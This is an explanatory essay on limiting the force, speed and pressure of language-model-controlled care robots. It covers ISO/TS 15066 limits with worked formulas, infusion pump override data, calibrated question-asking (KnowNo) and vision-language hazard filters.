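A designer could limit the total effect of repeated requests by shrinking the steps. If the first request doubles the force, the second multiplies it by 1.5, the third by 1.25, and each later one adds half the previous percentage, the force never passes 4.8 times its starting value. A robot that starts at 5 newtons would stay just under 24. But this works only if the robot remembers the whole series of requests, and if it mistakenly starts at 30 newtons, the force could still reach about 143. A fixed ceiling in newtons does not depend on the starting force or the robot's memory.

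### When people cannot feel the difference

The bounds also assume that the person can tell when they have had enough, and the BRIDGE study's most worrying safety result concerns this assumption.

In one of the study's conditions, the robot listened, paused for the usual time and then carried on as before. Participants noticed this in the scratching task, where at least three quarters of them rated their success at 2 or lower on a seven-point scale. In the washing task, at least three quarters rated it at 5 or higher, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for the working system. Some participants said they had felt the force change when it had not.

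Wang and colleagues connect this with psychological research on the illusion of control, in which people believe their own action caused whatever followed it. The robot paused after each command, and without a visible target, participants had little else to judge by.

With 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the ratings. The survey also asked whether participants had achieved the overall objective, and someone whose arm had been wiped four times might reasonably agree even if the pressure never changed. The study did not test whether people would notice a robot pressing much harder than they had asked. Pain would probably alert most people, though perhaps not someone with little feeling in the arm.

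Even so, it weakens the case for relying on a person's "yes, that's fine". If the woman notices an excess only once the force is t newtons above what she wanted, the bound on the excess rises from one step to t newtons plus one step. With 2-newton steps and a t of 6, she could receive 8 newtons too many even if she answers every question honestly. The amount of tea is easier to check because she can see the level rise, but she can't see how hot the tea is.

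It also affects what the robot can learn. A robot can learn what people mean by "firmly" by recording the forces they approve, but in this study that record would have included approvals of changes that never took place.

BRIDGE's spoken confirmation comes from the same model reply as the change, before the arm has moved, so it describes only the planned change. A confirmation based on the force sensor might help, because the woman could hear that the pressure had really doubled and compare that with what she felt.

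### What people do when a machine keeps asking

Hospitals have years of data on repeated requests for confirmation from infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein. Smart pumps compare the dose a nurse enters with limits the hospital has set for each drug. If the dose is past a soft limit, the pump displays a warning that the nurse may override. If it is past a hard limit, the pump will not run until the nurse changes the dose or leaves the checking software. The limits are meant to catch dosing errors that the US patient-safety agency AHRQ describes as 10- to 100-fold.

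*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of figures, covering 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Souza, Mourad and their colleagues all work for the pump manufacturer Baxter. They counted about one alert for every three infusions the software checked. Nurses overrode 92.9 per cent of soft-limit alerts on average. They overrode 97.8 per cent of a separate type of alert, which appears when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage. That type is the closest match to a robot asking, "This is twice as hard as before, are you sure?"

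Many alerts concern planned increases, which nurses are right to override, and the data do not show which overrides were mistakes, so a high override rate does not mean that nurses are careless. The alerts also had some effect. Nurses changed their entries about 136,000 times after a warning they could have dismissed, though they dismissed about 27 other warnings for each change.

Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as a correction, so their finding that hard limits accounted for 68 per cent of corrections is less impressive than it looks. The size of the blocked doses is better evidence. In a neonatal intensive care unit, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, found 160 attempts over three years to exceed a hard maximum, some at up to 29 times the permitted dose. They reviewed 20 of these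 and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other five looked like attempts to fill the tubing quickly.

Nurses in that unit overrode 79 per cent of the warnings about exceeding a soft maximum, even though only around 4 per cent of infusion starts produced any alert. Alerts tended to cluster, and a single patient accounted for three quarters of one month's total. Questions that are rare on average may therefore still feel constant to the person who gets them. But removing the warnings altogether would have lost many corrections, because the soft maximum led nurses to change or cancel 2,093 infusions, about 13 times the number of attempts that the hard maximum blocked.

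*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,995 overrides and 5,589 hard-limit blocks during 2023 at a hospital in Bogotá. The highest blocked entry for noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, was 350 times the maximum. Yet nurses ran 34 per cent of infusions in a basic mode that skips the drug library and both kinds of limit. Similarly, if a robot's force limit applied only in an optional care mode, anyone who left that mode would also lose the limit.

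The number of injuries these pumps have prevented is harder to determine. A review, *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, describes a two-year intensive-care study by Larsen and colleagues that credited pumps with preventing 1,136 errors. It estimated that this could have avoided at least 300 adverse events. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, however, describes a study by Husch and colleagues that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong medication in one hospital. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. Dose limits catch absurd entries well, but many wrong doses are plausible. Similarly, a force of 12 newtons may be fine for most forearms but hurt a badly bruised one.

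Fatigue changes the arithmetic of small steps. Suppose that, once the cup holds enough, the person approves each further step without looking with probability p. The average overshoot is then at most

s / (1 − p)

where s is the size of a step. With 10-millilitre steps, someone who never approves by reflex is at most 10 millilitres over. If they approve by reflex half the time, the average can reach 20 millilitres, and at nine times in ten it can reach 100. Very small steps may therefore be counterproductive, because more questions could push p up.

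A care-robot user with a cloth on their own arm feels the result of a wrong answer, while a nurse has several patients and many alarms to deal with. The BRIDGE study lasted a single session per person, too short to show whether people start approving automatically after months of daily use.

### Asking only when the robot is uncertain

If people stop paying attention to a robot's questions, the robot should ask only when the answer matters. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method designed to do this with a statistical guarantee.

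First, a language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then assigns each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the researchers corrected for this with conformal prediction. They collected 400 example situations with known correct answers and scored each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option. For a target of 85 per cent, the basic version of the method sorts these scores from low to high and takes the 341st.

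Suppose that score is 0.8. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It acts if one option remains and asks the person to choose if several remain. When a new situation resembles the examples, the correct option is among those it keeps at least 85 per cent of the time.

The tests included simple degree terms, such as "a few blocks". Volumes and forces fit the method less well, since someone must first divide them into a few options. If the robot asks whether "a bit" means 30 or 80 millilitres, the person may have no idea, although they would recognise the right amount in the cup. For such words, pouring a little and letting the person judge the amount often works better than asking aloud.

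KnowNo still asked for help often. In an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85 per cent, the robot asked in 67 per cent of trials. In a sorting task with a target of 75 per cent, it asked at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. It still asked less often than a simpler method tuned to the same success rate. With a weaker language model, KnowNo maintains its guarantee by asking the person more questions. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, KnowNo still met its target but needed help 86 per cent of the time.

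The guarantee is worded as covering task completion, but it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan the person chooses. In the office kitchen, the plan was right 87 per cent of the time, but the robot completed the task in only 76 per cent of trials, below the 85 per cent target. The guarantee also assumes that the person is attentive. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo treats every answer as correct. If the robot asks in 67 per cent of cases and people answer wrongly one time in ten, the guaranteed rate drops from 85 to about 78 per cent, even if the robot carries out every plan successfully.

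Every failure also counts the same, whether the robot moves the wrong block or pours scalding tea into a full cup. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, mentions a later extension by Lidard and colleagues that takes into account the risk of choosing the wrong action. A stricter target for dangerous tasks would also help, but the robot would have to ask more questions. *Conf-Gen* (2026) shows the same trade-off for a chatbot. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the chatbot has asked enough to make the request unambiguous before it answers, but not that the answer is right. The higher the chosen probability, the more clarifications the chatbot has to ask for.

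Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do what it plans. Their system samples several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, always with "none of these" as an option. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot performs it, and if several remain, it asks. If only "none" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct its movements, and then learns from the corrections. The method guarantees that the system picks the right response at a chosen rate, again for situations like those in the calibration set. For a care robot, much would depend on whether the descriptions included details such as force, because "the robot wipes the forearm" is true whether it presses with 5 newtons or 50.

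Without such calibration, models ask for clarification much less reliably. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three language models on instructions to place puzzle-like pieces, given as images or as text. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in at most 3.5 per cent of turns, and GPT-5 in 17 to 24 per cent. With images, GPT-5 asked in 22 per cent of the turns where an earlier participant had placed the wrong piece, and in 11 per cent of the others. This was better than asking at random, but GPT-5 still didn't ask in most of the turns where a question might have helped. The models' own uncertainty predicted their errors only slightly better than chance.

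Even well-calibrated questions don't fully protect against repeated requests. When the woman says "harder", her meaning may be clear, and the robot can be right to increase the force without asking. If she says it four times, the robot can be equally confident each time, yet the planned force rises from 5 newtons to 80.

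## Fixed limits on force, pressure and speed

A hard limit caps the force however many times a person asks for "harder", and it needs no information about what the person said. The software may misread an adverb, double the wrong starting value or misplace a decimal point. If the controller limits the force to 30 newtons, the person gets at most 30 newtons in every case, so nobody has to predict which mistake the software will make.

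The standards writers' case for limits is strong. The fractile rule needs the distribution of what speakers want, and KnowNo needs hundreds of example situations with known answers. A limit depends on properties of bodies and machines, such as how much force hurts a forearm, how heavy the robot's arm is and how fast it can stop. Engineers can measure these before anyone uses the robot, and the figures stay valid when the manufacturer replaces the language model.

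*Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It ranks protective measures by priority. Designers should first remove a hazard or reduce it through the design itself. They should then use measures such as limiting force and speed to control the hazard before it can reach anyone. Information, training and protective equipment come last. A spoken confirmation, such as "are you sure?", would probably belong in this last group.

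### Four methods, one of which permits collisions

ISO lists four methods, which a designer can use alone or together. With a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space, and a safety function checks that it does. In hand guiding, the person steers the arm by hand. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from a person to stop before reaching them. Power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch people but keeps the force and pressure of the contact below set values.

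A robot that washes someone's arm needs the fourth method. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* (2016), by the gripper maker Robotiq, describes it as the only method in which a moving robot may bump into a person. Hand guiding also involves touch, but the person starts it. Before 2016, the main robot standard, ISO 10218, required that these collisions not injure anyone, but it did not specify how much force was too much.

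The permitted force depends on whether the body part can move away. In quasi-static contact it can't, so the limits are lower. In transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, the limits are generally twice as high. However, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the limits for the skull, forehead and face are the same for both kinds of contact.

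*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's body model, which lists the largest quasi-static force, the tissue stiffness and the effective mass (the mass a blow has to set in motion) for each of 12 body regions. The last two columns below add the resulting speed limits for a robot with an effective mass of 11 kilograms, using the formula derived in the next part.

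| Body region | Quasi-static force | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, free to recoil | Speed limit, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.19 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| Neck | 150 N | 50 N/mm | 1.2 kg | 1.29 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.76 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
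| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.60 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.75 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Pelvis | 180 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.78 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 N | 30 N/mm | 3 kg | 1.13 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.23 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.64 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
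| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.34 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

A body part's effective mass includes the mass of whatever moves with it. Zanella and colleagues put the mass of an average man's forearm at about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification uses 2 to include part of the upper arm and shoulder. A standing person's leg cannot recoil, so its effective mass is that of the whole body.

These values are still current. ISO 10218 was revised in 2025 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). Its second part, ISO 10218-2:2025, covers installing a robot for a particular job and incorporates most of the 2016 specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the documents clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) and found that the force and pressure limits, now in Annex M, had kept their values.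 Zanella and colleagues also describe them as unchanged.

The values in Annex M are guidance because the annex is informative, although the binding text refers to it. The binding text also requires the robot's installer to measure forces and pressures during contact. Later editions may change the values. The German accident insurers' association (DGUV) reports in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that it has submitted results from newer collision tests to the standards committees.

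The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the robot, its tool, its task program and the objects it handles. An arm may therefore meet the limits when it holds a washcloth but fail them when it holds a comb.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can't control the force of a collision directly, because the force builds up only after contact. It can control its speed beforehand, so the force limit has to become a speed limit. The conversion treats the struck tissue as a spring with stiffness k, in newtons per metre. A spring that pushes back with force F has stored the energy

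E = F² / (2k)

Suppose a robot with effective mass m_R approaches at speed v and strikes a body part with effective mass m_H, which is at rest. The tissue compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up. At the deepest compression both move at the same speed, u, and because total momentum does not change,

u = m_R × v / (m_R + m_H)

At that moment the pair has less kinetic energy than the robot brought. The difference is in the compressed tissue:

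E = ½ × m_R × v² − ½ × (m_R + m_H) × u² = ½ × μ × v²

The symbol μ (mu) stands for the reduced mass, which combines the two masses and is always smaller than either:

μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

Setting the two expressions for E equal, with F at its permitted maximum, gives the fastest permitted approach:

v = F / √(μ × k)

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) points out that the specification models a collision as fully inelastic, meaning that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the result holds without this assumption, because the force peaks at the deepest compression, before any bounce.

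For the robot's effective mass, the specification uses a simple rule:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

where M is the mass of all the robot's moving parts and m_L is the payload, including the tool. An arm with 18 kilograms of moving parts that carries a 2-kilogram teapot has an effective mass of 11 kilograms. The rule counts the teapot only as weight, since ISO treats hot materials as a separate hazard.

A hand and a chest have the same transient limit, twice 140 or 280 newtons, but the permitted speeds differ. For the hand, μ is 0.57 kilograms and k is 75,000 newtons per metre:

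v = 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.36 metres per second

For the chest, μ is 8.6 kilograms and k is 25,000:

v = 280 / √(8.6 × 25,000) ≈ 0.60 metres per second

When a robot hits a person's hand, it transfers little energy because the hand is light and moves aside. The chest is softer, which reduces the force of the impact, but it hardly moves away, so the robot transfers more energy to it.

The speed in the formula is the speed of approach, which includes the person's movement. If someone reaches toward the arm at half a metre per second, the robot may contribute only 0.86 of the 1.36 metres per second allowed. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to stay safe if a person ran into it while it was standing still, a case that no limit on the robot's motion can resolve.

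The half-mass rule is also crude, because the mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, call the rule incorrect, citing experiments by Kirschner and colleagues. In many poses the rule overstates the mass and slows the robot unnecessarily, but sometimes it understates the mass. If the true mass were 20 kilograms instead of 11, a blow to the chest at the permitted 0.60 metres per second would produce about 348 newtons, roughly a quarter above the limit. The force on a free hand would rise by only about 1 per cent, because μ depends mostly on the hand's small mass.

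### What the limits do to "quickly" and "firmly"

Suppose someone asks the robot to bring the tea "quickly". They would be happy with half a metre per second, but the software chooses 2 metres per second. The same formula, rearranged, gives the collision force as v × √(μ × k). At 2 metres per second, that is 413 newtons on a free hand, about one and a half times the limit, and 929 newtons on the chest, more than three times the limit.

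A hard limit caps the arm's speed at 1.36 metres per second if it can strike only a hand, or 0.60 if it can also strike a chest, whether the commanded speed is 5 metres per second or 20. Often the robot can't identify what it might hit, so it has to use the lowest limit for any body part within reach. If that includes a face, the robot can move at no more than 0.13 metres per second, so its tasks will take longer.

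The cap does not prevent errors that keep the speed below it. If the person had said "slowly", wanting 0.1 metres per second, and the software chose 0.5, a cap of 0.60 would have no effect, and the robot would move five times as fast as the person wanted.

A trapped hand needs a much lower speed. Say the older woman's hand is resting on the arm of her chair when the robot brings the washcloth down on it. The hand can't move away, so in the formula it behaves as if its mass were infinite, and μ becomes the full 11 kilograms. The force limit drops to 140 newtons:

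v = 140 / √(11 × 75,000) ≈ 0.15 metres per second

That is about a ninth of the speed for a free hand. Zanella and colleagues warn that the specification lowers the force limit for this case but doesn't change the body part's mass. An engineer who followed that method would put 140 newtons and 0.6 kilograms into the formula and allow 0.68 metres per second. For a trapped hand, the spring model predicts about 616 newtons at that speed, more than four times the limit.

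Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, found that the specification defines quasi-static contact in two ways. One definition requires only that the body part can't move freely, while the other also requires the force to last for an extended time. A robot that traps a hand and retreats quickly makes quasi-static contact under the first definition and, arguably, transient contact under the second. For the 11-kilogram robot, the speed limit is 0.15 or 0.31 metres per second, depending on which definition is used.

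A single low speed for all situations doesn't avoid the problem. The final draft of the 2025 standard includes a reduced-speed mode that treats contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. Thumm and colleagues criticise this mode because a heavy robot can still exceed the force limits. By the formula, the 11-kilogram robot at that speed would press a trapped hand with 227 newtons.

Once the cloth is on the skin, the arm barely moves any closer, so the force limit matters more than the speed limit. Suppose the woman says "firmly", wanting 15 newtons, and the software chooses 200. The controller cuts this to 140, which is still more than nine times what she wanted and about the level at which pain begins, by the specification's estimate.

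The tabulated force is therefore a poor limit for a washing robot, and a designer can choose a lower one. With a hard limit of 30 newtons, a request for 200 produces 30, and repeated doubling from 5 newtons gives 10, 20 and then 30, where it stays. However, a person who really wants 40 newtons cannot get it. A lower limit blocks more misreadings but also more requests that the robot understood correctly, and the standards do not specify the maximum force for a comfortable wash.

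### How the pressure can be too high when the force is not

Force limits alone do not protect skin from a small contact, because the same force on a smaller area produces higher pressure. The specification therefore also sets pressure limits for 29 areas of the body.

Suppose the limits for part of a trapped hand are 140 newtons of force and 200 newtons per square centimetre of pressure. A robot pressing with 100 newtons through a flat pad of 4 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 25 newtons per square centimetre, so it is within both limits. If the pad slips and the corner of its metal holder touches the skin over a quarter of a square centimetre, the pressure rises to 400 newtons per square centimetre, twice the limit, while a force sensor in the wrist still reads 100 newtons.

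To respect the pressure limit p through a corner of area A, the robot may press with at most

F = p × A = 200 × 0.25 = 50 newtons

The speed limit shrinks in the same proportion. For the trapped hand it falls from 0.15 metres per second to about 0.06.

Zanella and colleagues state that the tabulated forces assume a contact area of no more than 1 square centimetre, so a robot that touches people over 2 square centimetres could move twice as fast. But power and force limiting, as Benzi and colleagues describe it, restricts both force and pressure. A broader pad lowers the pressure without changing the total force's effect on the bones and joints underneath, so a cautious designer would apply whichever limit is reached first.

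Few robots can measure the area of contact while they work, so designers mostly limit pressure in advance by rounding edges, enlarging surfaces and adding padding. Hartmann and colleagues list all three among the 2025 standard's measures. Designers must then measure the resulting pressure with an instrument that yields like human tissue. This works for parts that the designer has seen, but when a household robot picks up a fork, it has an edge that nobody tested and still uses the force limit set for the washcloth.

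### What makes a limit hard

Because a limit is only as dependable as the mechanism that enforces it, safety engineers keep that mechanism separate from the software that plans the task and require it to meet a stated reliability. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, has five performance levels, a to e. A safety function fails dangerously when it can no longer protect people, whether or not an accident follows. On average, this may happen at most about once in 100,000 hours at level b and about once in a million hours at level d.

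According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard requires level d for most industrial robots. Level b is enough for Class I robots, whose arms have a mass of at most 10 kilograms, push with at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 0.25 metres per second. A care robot this weak would offer some protection even with its safety functions switched off, because no misreading could make it press with 80 newtons.

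The protection often has two layers. An ordinary part of the controller reduces the commanded speed to the limit, so the robot completes the task slowly. A safety-rated function measures the arm's actual speed and stops the arm if it is moving too fast, even if the first layer has failed. If the control system detects a failure in its own safety-related parts, ISO requires a protective stop, and the robot may resume only after a deliberate restart with the operator outside the shared workspace.

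ISO also requires a password or something similar to protect the settings. A checksum, a short code computed from the settings, reveals any change to them. An enabling device is a switch that a person must hold for the robot to move. If a robot relies on its limiting functions instead of an enabling device, those functions must stay active at all times. Otherwise people could switch them off, much as nurses in Bogotá bypassed their pumps' dose limits.

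Stopping takes time, and in a collision there is very little of it. In the spring model, the time from first touch to the greatest force is

t = (π/2) × √(μ/k)

For the 11-kilogram robot this is about 4 milliseconds on a free hand and 29 on a chest. An arm that takes a tenth of a second to detect contact, brake and stop delivers the full blow before it stops. Thumm and colleagues also conclude from experiments that detecting a contact and then stopping does little to reduce the first peak, though it does reduce the squeezing that follows. The speed limit therefore has to apply before contact.

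Delay also matters when the robot presses slowly. Suppose a rigidly controlled arm pushes on a trapped hand at 1 centimetre a second and needs a tenth of a second to stop after its force sensor reaches the limit. It travels another millimetre, and with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the force rises by 75 newtons. To keep the force below 140 newtons, the safety function has to react at 65. At 2 centimetres a second, the extra force alone would be 150 newtons, so no setting would be low enough. The 2025 standard has separate safety functions for limiting stopping time and stopping distance, which give the designer the upper bound that such calculations need.

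A limit in a prompt meets none of these conditions. The language model in BRIDGE can return a fivefold increase despite its prompt, and nobody can state how many hours will pass before it does. Even KnowNo, a carefully calibrated planner, has a success target of 85 per cent, which allows a wrong plan in 15 of every 100 situations.

A line of ordinary program code that replaces any force above 30 newtons with 30 is much better, since it does the same thing every time. It still isn't a hard limit, because it checks only the force the software requests, and the arm may deliver a different one, as it did in Wu and colleagues' tests on a real robot. Another part of the program may send commands that bypass the check, and if a language model writes the task code, it may leave the line out. In *Towards Human-Centered Robot Programming*, Nini describes a system he built in which a language model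 writes a plan and a separate program checks it before running it. He summarizes the outcome as "bounded action space and deterministic execution, not certified safety".

BRIDGE caps speed at 0.1 metres per second, which is slow enough for an 11-kilogram robot in every case in the table except a trapped face. Whether this cap is a hard limit also depends on where it runs and what happens when the software around it fails.

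### The cost in speed, and limits that vary with distance

The main objection to fixed limits is that they make robots slow, even when there is nobody to hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much they would slow the Panda, a light research arm, with no tool or payload. The arm could average about 1.69 metres per second if its speed limit were based on its effective mass in each pose and it could strike only a free forearm. Using the half-mass rule and allowing for a trapped forearm would reduce its speed to 20 per cent of that. Also allowing for a blow to the face would reduce it to 6 per cent of the first figure, or 0.10 metres per second.

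Hartmann and colleagues expect the required test measurements to lengthen installation and raise engineering costs, even for simple applications. They conclude that separation monitoring or an ordinary barrier will often be the better choice for jobs that need higher speeds.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose keeping the force limit and making the arm behave as if it were lighter. Their controller adjusts how the arm responds to a push, which lowers the effective mass in the formula and so raises the permitted speed. In simulations of two arms, the controller allowed faster movement than conventional controllers. The increase in speed relies on the controller reacting while the force is still building up, within about 4 milliseconds for a free hand. The permitted speed would also depend on control software that would need a safety rating.

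A more common reply is that the limit can change with distance. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot may move fast as long as it could stop before a person reached it. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

S = v_H × (t_r + t_s) + v_R × t_r + b + c

where v_H is the person's speed toward the robot, v_R is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the arm takes to brake, b is the distance it covers while braking, and c is a margin for errors in measuring positions. The full formulas, which Hartmann and colleagues place in Annex L, are a binding part of the 2025 standard, unlike the force limits.

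Suppose a person may approach at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves at 1, and it needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake steadily. The person covers 64 centimetres in that time and the robot 25, so the two must be at least 89 centimetres apart, plus the margin. If the software misreads "quickly" and doubles the robot's speed, the same brakes need 0.6 seconds, and the distance grows to 1.92 metres. As long as the system enforces the longer distance, the misreading doesn't make contact any more likely, because the robot has to start slowing down earlier.

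Designers can combine the two methods, so that the robot moves quickly when people are far away and slows to a safe contact speed as they approach. Thumm and colleagues go further with their SARA shield system. In every control cycle, it calculates everywhere the robot and each part of the person's body could reach in the next moments. If they could touch, it checks whether the body part might be trapped and compares the arm's energy with a threshold for that body part and type of contact. The robot makes its next movement only if the check succeeds, and otherwise follows a braking path that has already passed the check. The researchers report that this made the robot significantly faster than earlier safe methods did, because it didn't have to treat every possible contact as a trapped one.

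Their guarantee assumes that the system can measure the person's position with a known maximum error and delay, as a motion-tracking system did in their experiments. With a varying limit, whatever locates the person becomes part of the safety system and must be about as reliable as the rest of it, because a robot that fails to detect someone will apply the limit for an empty room. Zanella and colleagues report that most industrial sites don't use such systems, partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer something simpler.

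Distance also helps with some tasks more than others. A robot carrying tea across an empty kitchen can move fast for most of the way, but one washing a person's forearm is in contact with them throughout. Only the contact limits apply to the washing robot, and these depend on how heavy its arm is in that pose, how much of the tool touches the skin and whether the person can pull their arm away.

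## Letting a model judge the hazard in context

A limit of 30 newtons stays the same whether the robot is holding a sponge or scissors, and a limit of 100 millilitres stays the same whether it is pouring iced water or scalding tea. Neither limit changes when a three-year-old climbs onto the next chair. A designer could set every limit for the worst case, but the robot would then wash a healthy adult's arm as cautiously as a burned one and pour cold water a mouthful at a time.

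The argument for using a model is that the missing facts are often visible. A camera can show steam above the cup, a blade in the gripper or a child's hand on the table, and a vision-language model may recognise them. The system can then tighten its limits while the hazard lasts. The model may also catch a harmful request that contains no unusual number, such as giving a toddler a full cup of hot tea.

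In the systems researchers have built so far, the model picks from a list of tested settings, writes constraints for a mathematical filter to enforce, or calls tools whose parameters have fixed ranges.

### Looking up tested settings

*SafeHumanoid* (Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot that changes the stiffness, damping and speed of its arms according to what its camera shows. The camera sends one or two images a second to a separate computer, where a vision-language model fills in a fixed form with entries for the task, the main object, its fragility, whether a person is present and how confident the model is. A second program then finds the closest match to the completed form among 16 stored scenarios.

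Each scenario comes with stiffness and damping gains for 14 arm joints and one of three speeds. The robot's own computer applies them 50 times a second:

torque = K_p × position error + K_d × velocity error + gravity compensation

K_p is the stiffness gain and K_d is the damping gain. The stored values of K_p range from 10 to 60, so the same position error can produce up to six times as much corrective torque in one scenario as in another. When a hand comes into view, the system typically lowers K_p, raises K_d and slows the arm.

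The model uses only predefined sets of gains. Mahmoud and colleagues tried each set on the robot, discarded those that caused excessive force peaks, and checked the rest against ISO's guidance. The robot switches to a conservative profile if two scenarios match almost equally well, if none matches well enough, or if it loses its connection.

The settings changed as intended in six tabletop tasks, even for a pin, which was not in the database. But the researchers defined success as the right change in settings and report no contact forces from these trials, so the results don't show how hard the arm would have pressed on a hand.

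Lower stiffness does not cap the force either. By the spring formula for grip force, a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre gives 5 newtons when the target is one centimetre below the skin, and 50 newtons when the software mistakenly places it ten centimetres below. Halving the stiffness halves both forces, but a target set too deep can still produce any force the motors allow.

The system took up to 1.4 seconds to respond, which Mahmoud and colleagues call unsatisfactory for fast interaction. In that time, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 70 centimetres, still using settings chosen for an empty table. The form also has no entry for temperature, sharpness or the person's age. A cup of scalding tea could therefore get the same settings as a cup of cold water, though the reason for using a model is largely to tell them apart.

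### Turning a judgment into a boundary

A language model can also identify what would be dangerous and leave the calculations to a filter. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues first build a three-dimensional map of the room with each object labeled. They then ask GPT-4o about the object in the gripper and each object nearby. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are that the cup must not pass above the laptop, that the arm should be cautious near it, and that the cup must stay upright.

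The filter enforces the first two answers with a control barrier function. This is a quantity h that is positive where the robot may be, zero at the boundary and negative in the forbidden region. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that shrinks to zero at the boundary. With α(h) = h², a robot at h = 0.4 may let h fall by at most 0.16 per second. "Caution" replaces h² with h²/4, which lowers the maximum to 0.04. At the fastest permitted approach, h takes 2.5 seconds to fall from 0.4 to 0.2 in the ordinary case and 10 seconds with caution, and it never reaches zero in either case.

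The filter solves this problem 45 times a second. It looks for joint speeds that satisfy every inequality and are as close as possible to the commanded ones, so it leaves safe commands almost unchanged.

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter with a person steering the arm remotely. With a cup of water near some books, the arm violated a constraint 70 per cent of the time without a filter and 65 per cent of the time with one that prevented only collisions. With the full filter, it violated none in any of the 40 runs. However, the language model had written the constraints that defined a violation, so this result shows that the filter enforces those constraints but not whether they were the right ones.

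On a separate set of more than 50 constraints with known answers, GPT-4o found 99 per cent of the correct ones when the researchers asked about one relationship at a time, but only 60 per cent of the constraints it proposed were correct. At those rates, it would propose about 66 unnecessary constraints for a home with 100 real ones. Unnecessary constraints are safer than missing ones, although each may block a harmless movement. The researchers also adjusted their prompt until its accuracy on a validation set satisfied them, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

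The filter is less strict about keeping the cup upright. It only penalizes rotation, because a strict rule against tilting could leave the robot with no permitted movement. The penalty reduced the typical rotation speed by 75 per cent, which helps when the robot carries tea. But a robot has to tilt the pot to pour, so the constraint would have to be lifted just when the risk of a scald is highest. The filter also has no rule for how much tea should come out.

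### When the limit comes from a word of degree

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) lets people state the constraints themselves, in sentences such as "move slowly near the bed". GPT-4o turns the sentence into a short record naming the object and a maximum speed. A filter then simulates possible movements and overrides any command that would break the limit.

The model produced a correct record in 52 of 60 attempts and a request for clarification in the other eight. In simulation, the robot followed instructions about pace in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent with a filter that only avoided obstacles.

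But "slowly" is itself a degree term, and the filter enforces whatever speed limit the model assigns to it. If someone wants 0.2 metres per second and the model writes 0.8, the filter will let the robot move at up to 0.8. Feng and colleagues don't report measuring how slowly people wanted the robot to move, so a record counted as correct could still contain the wrong speed.
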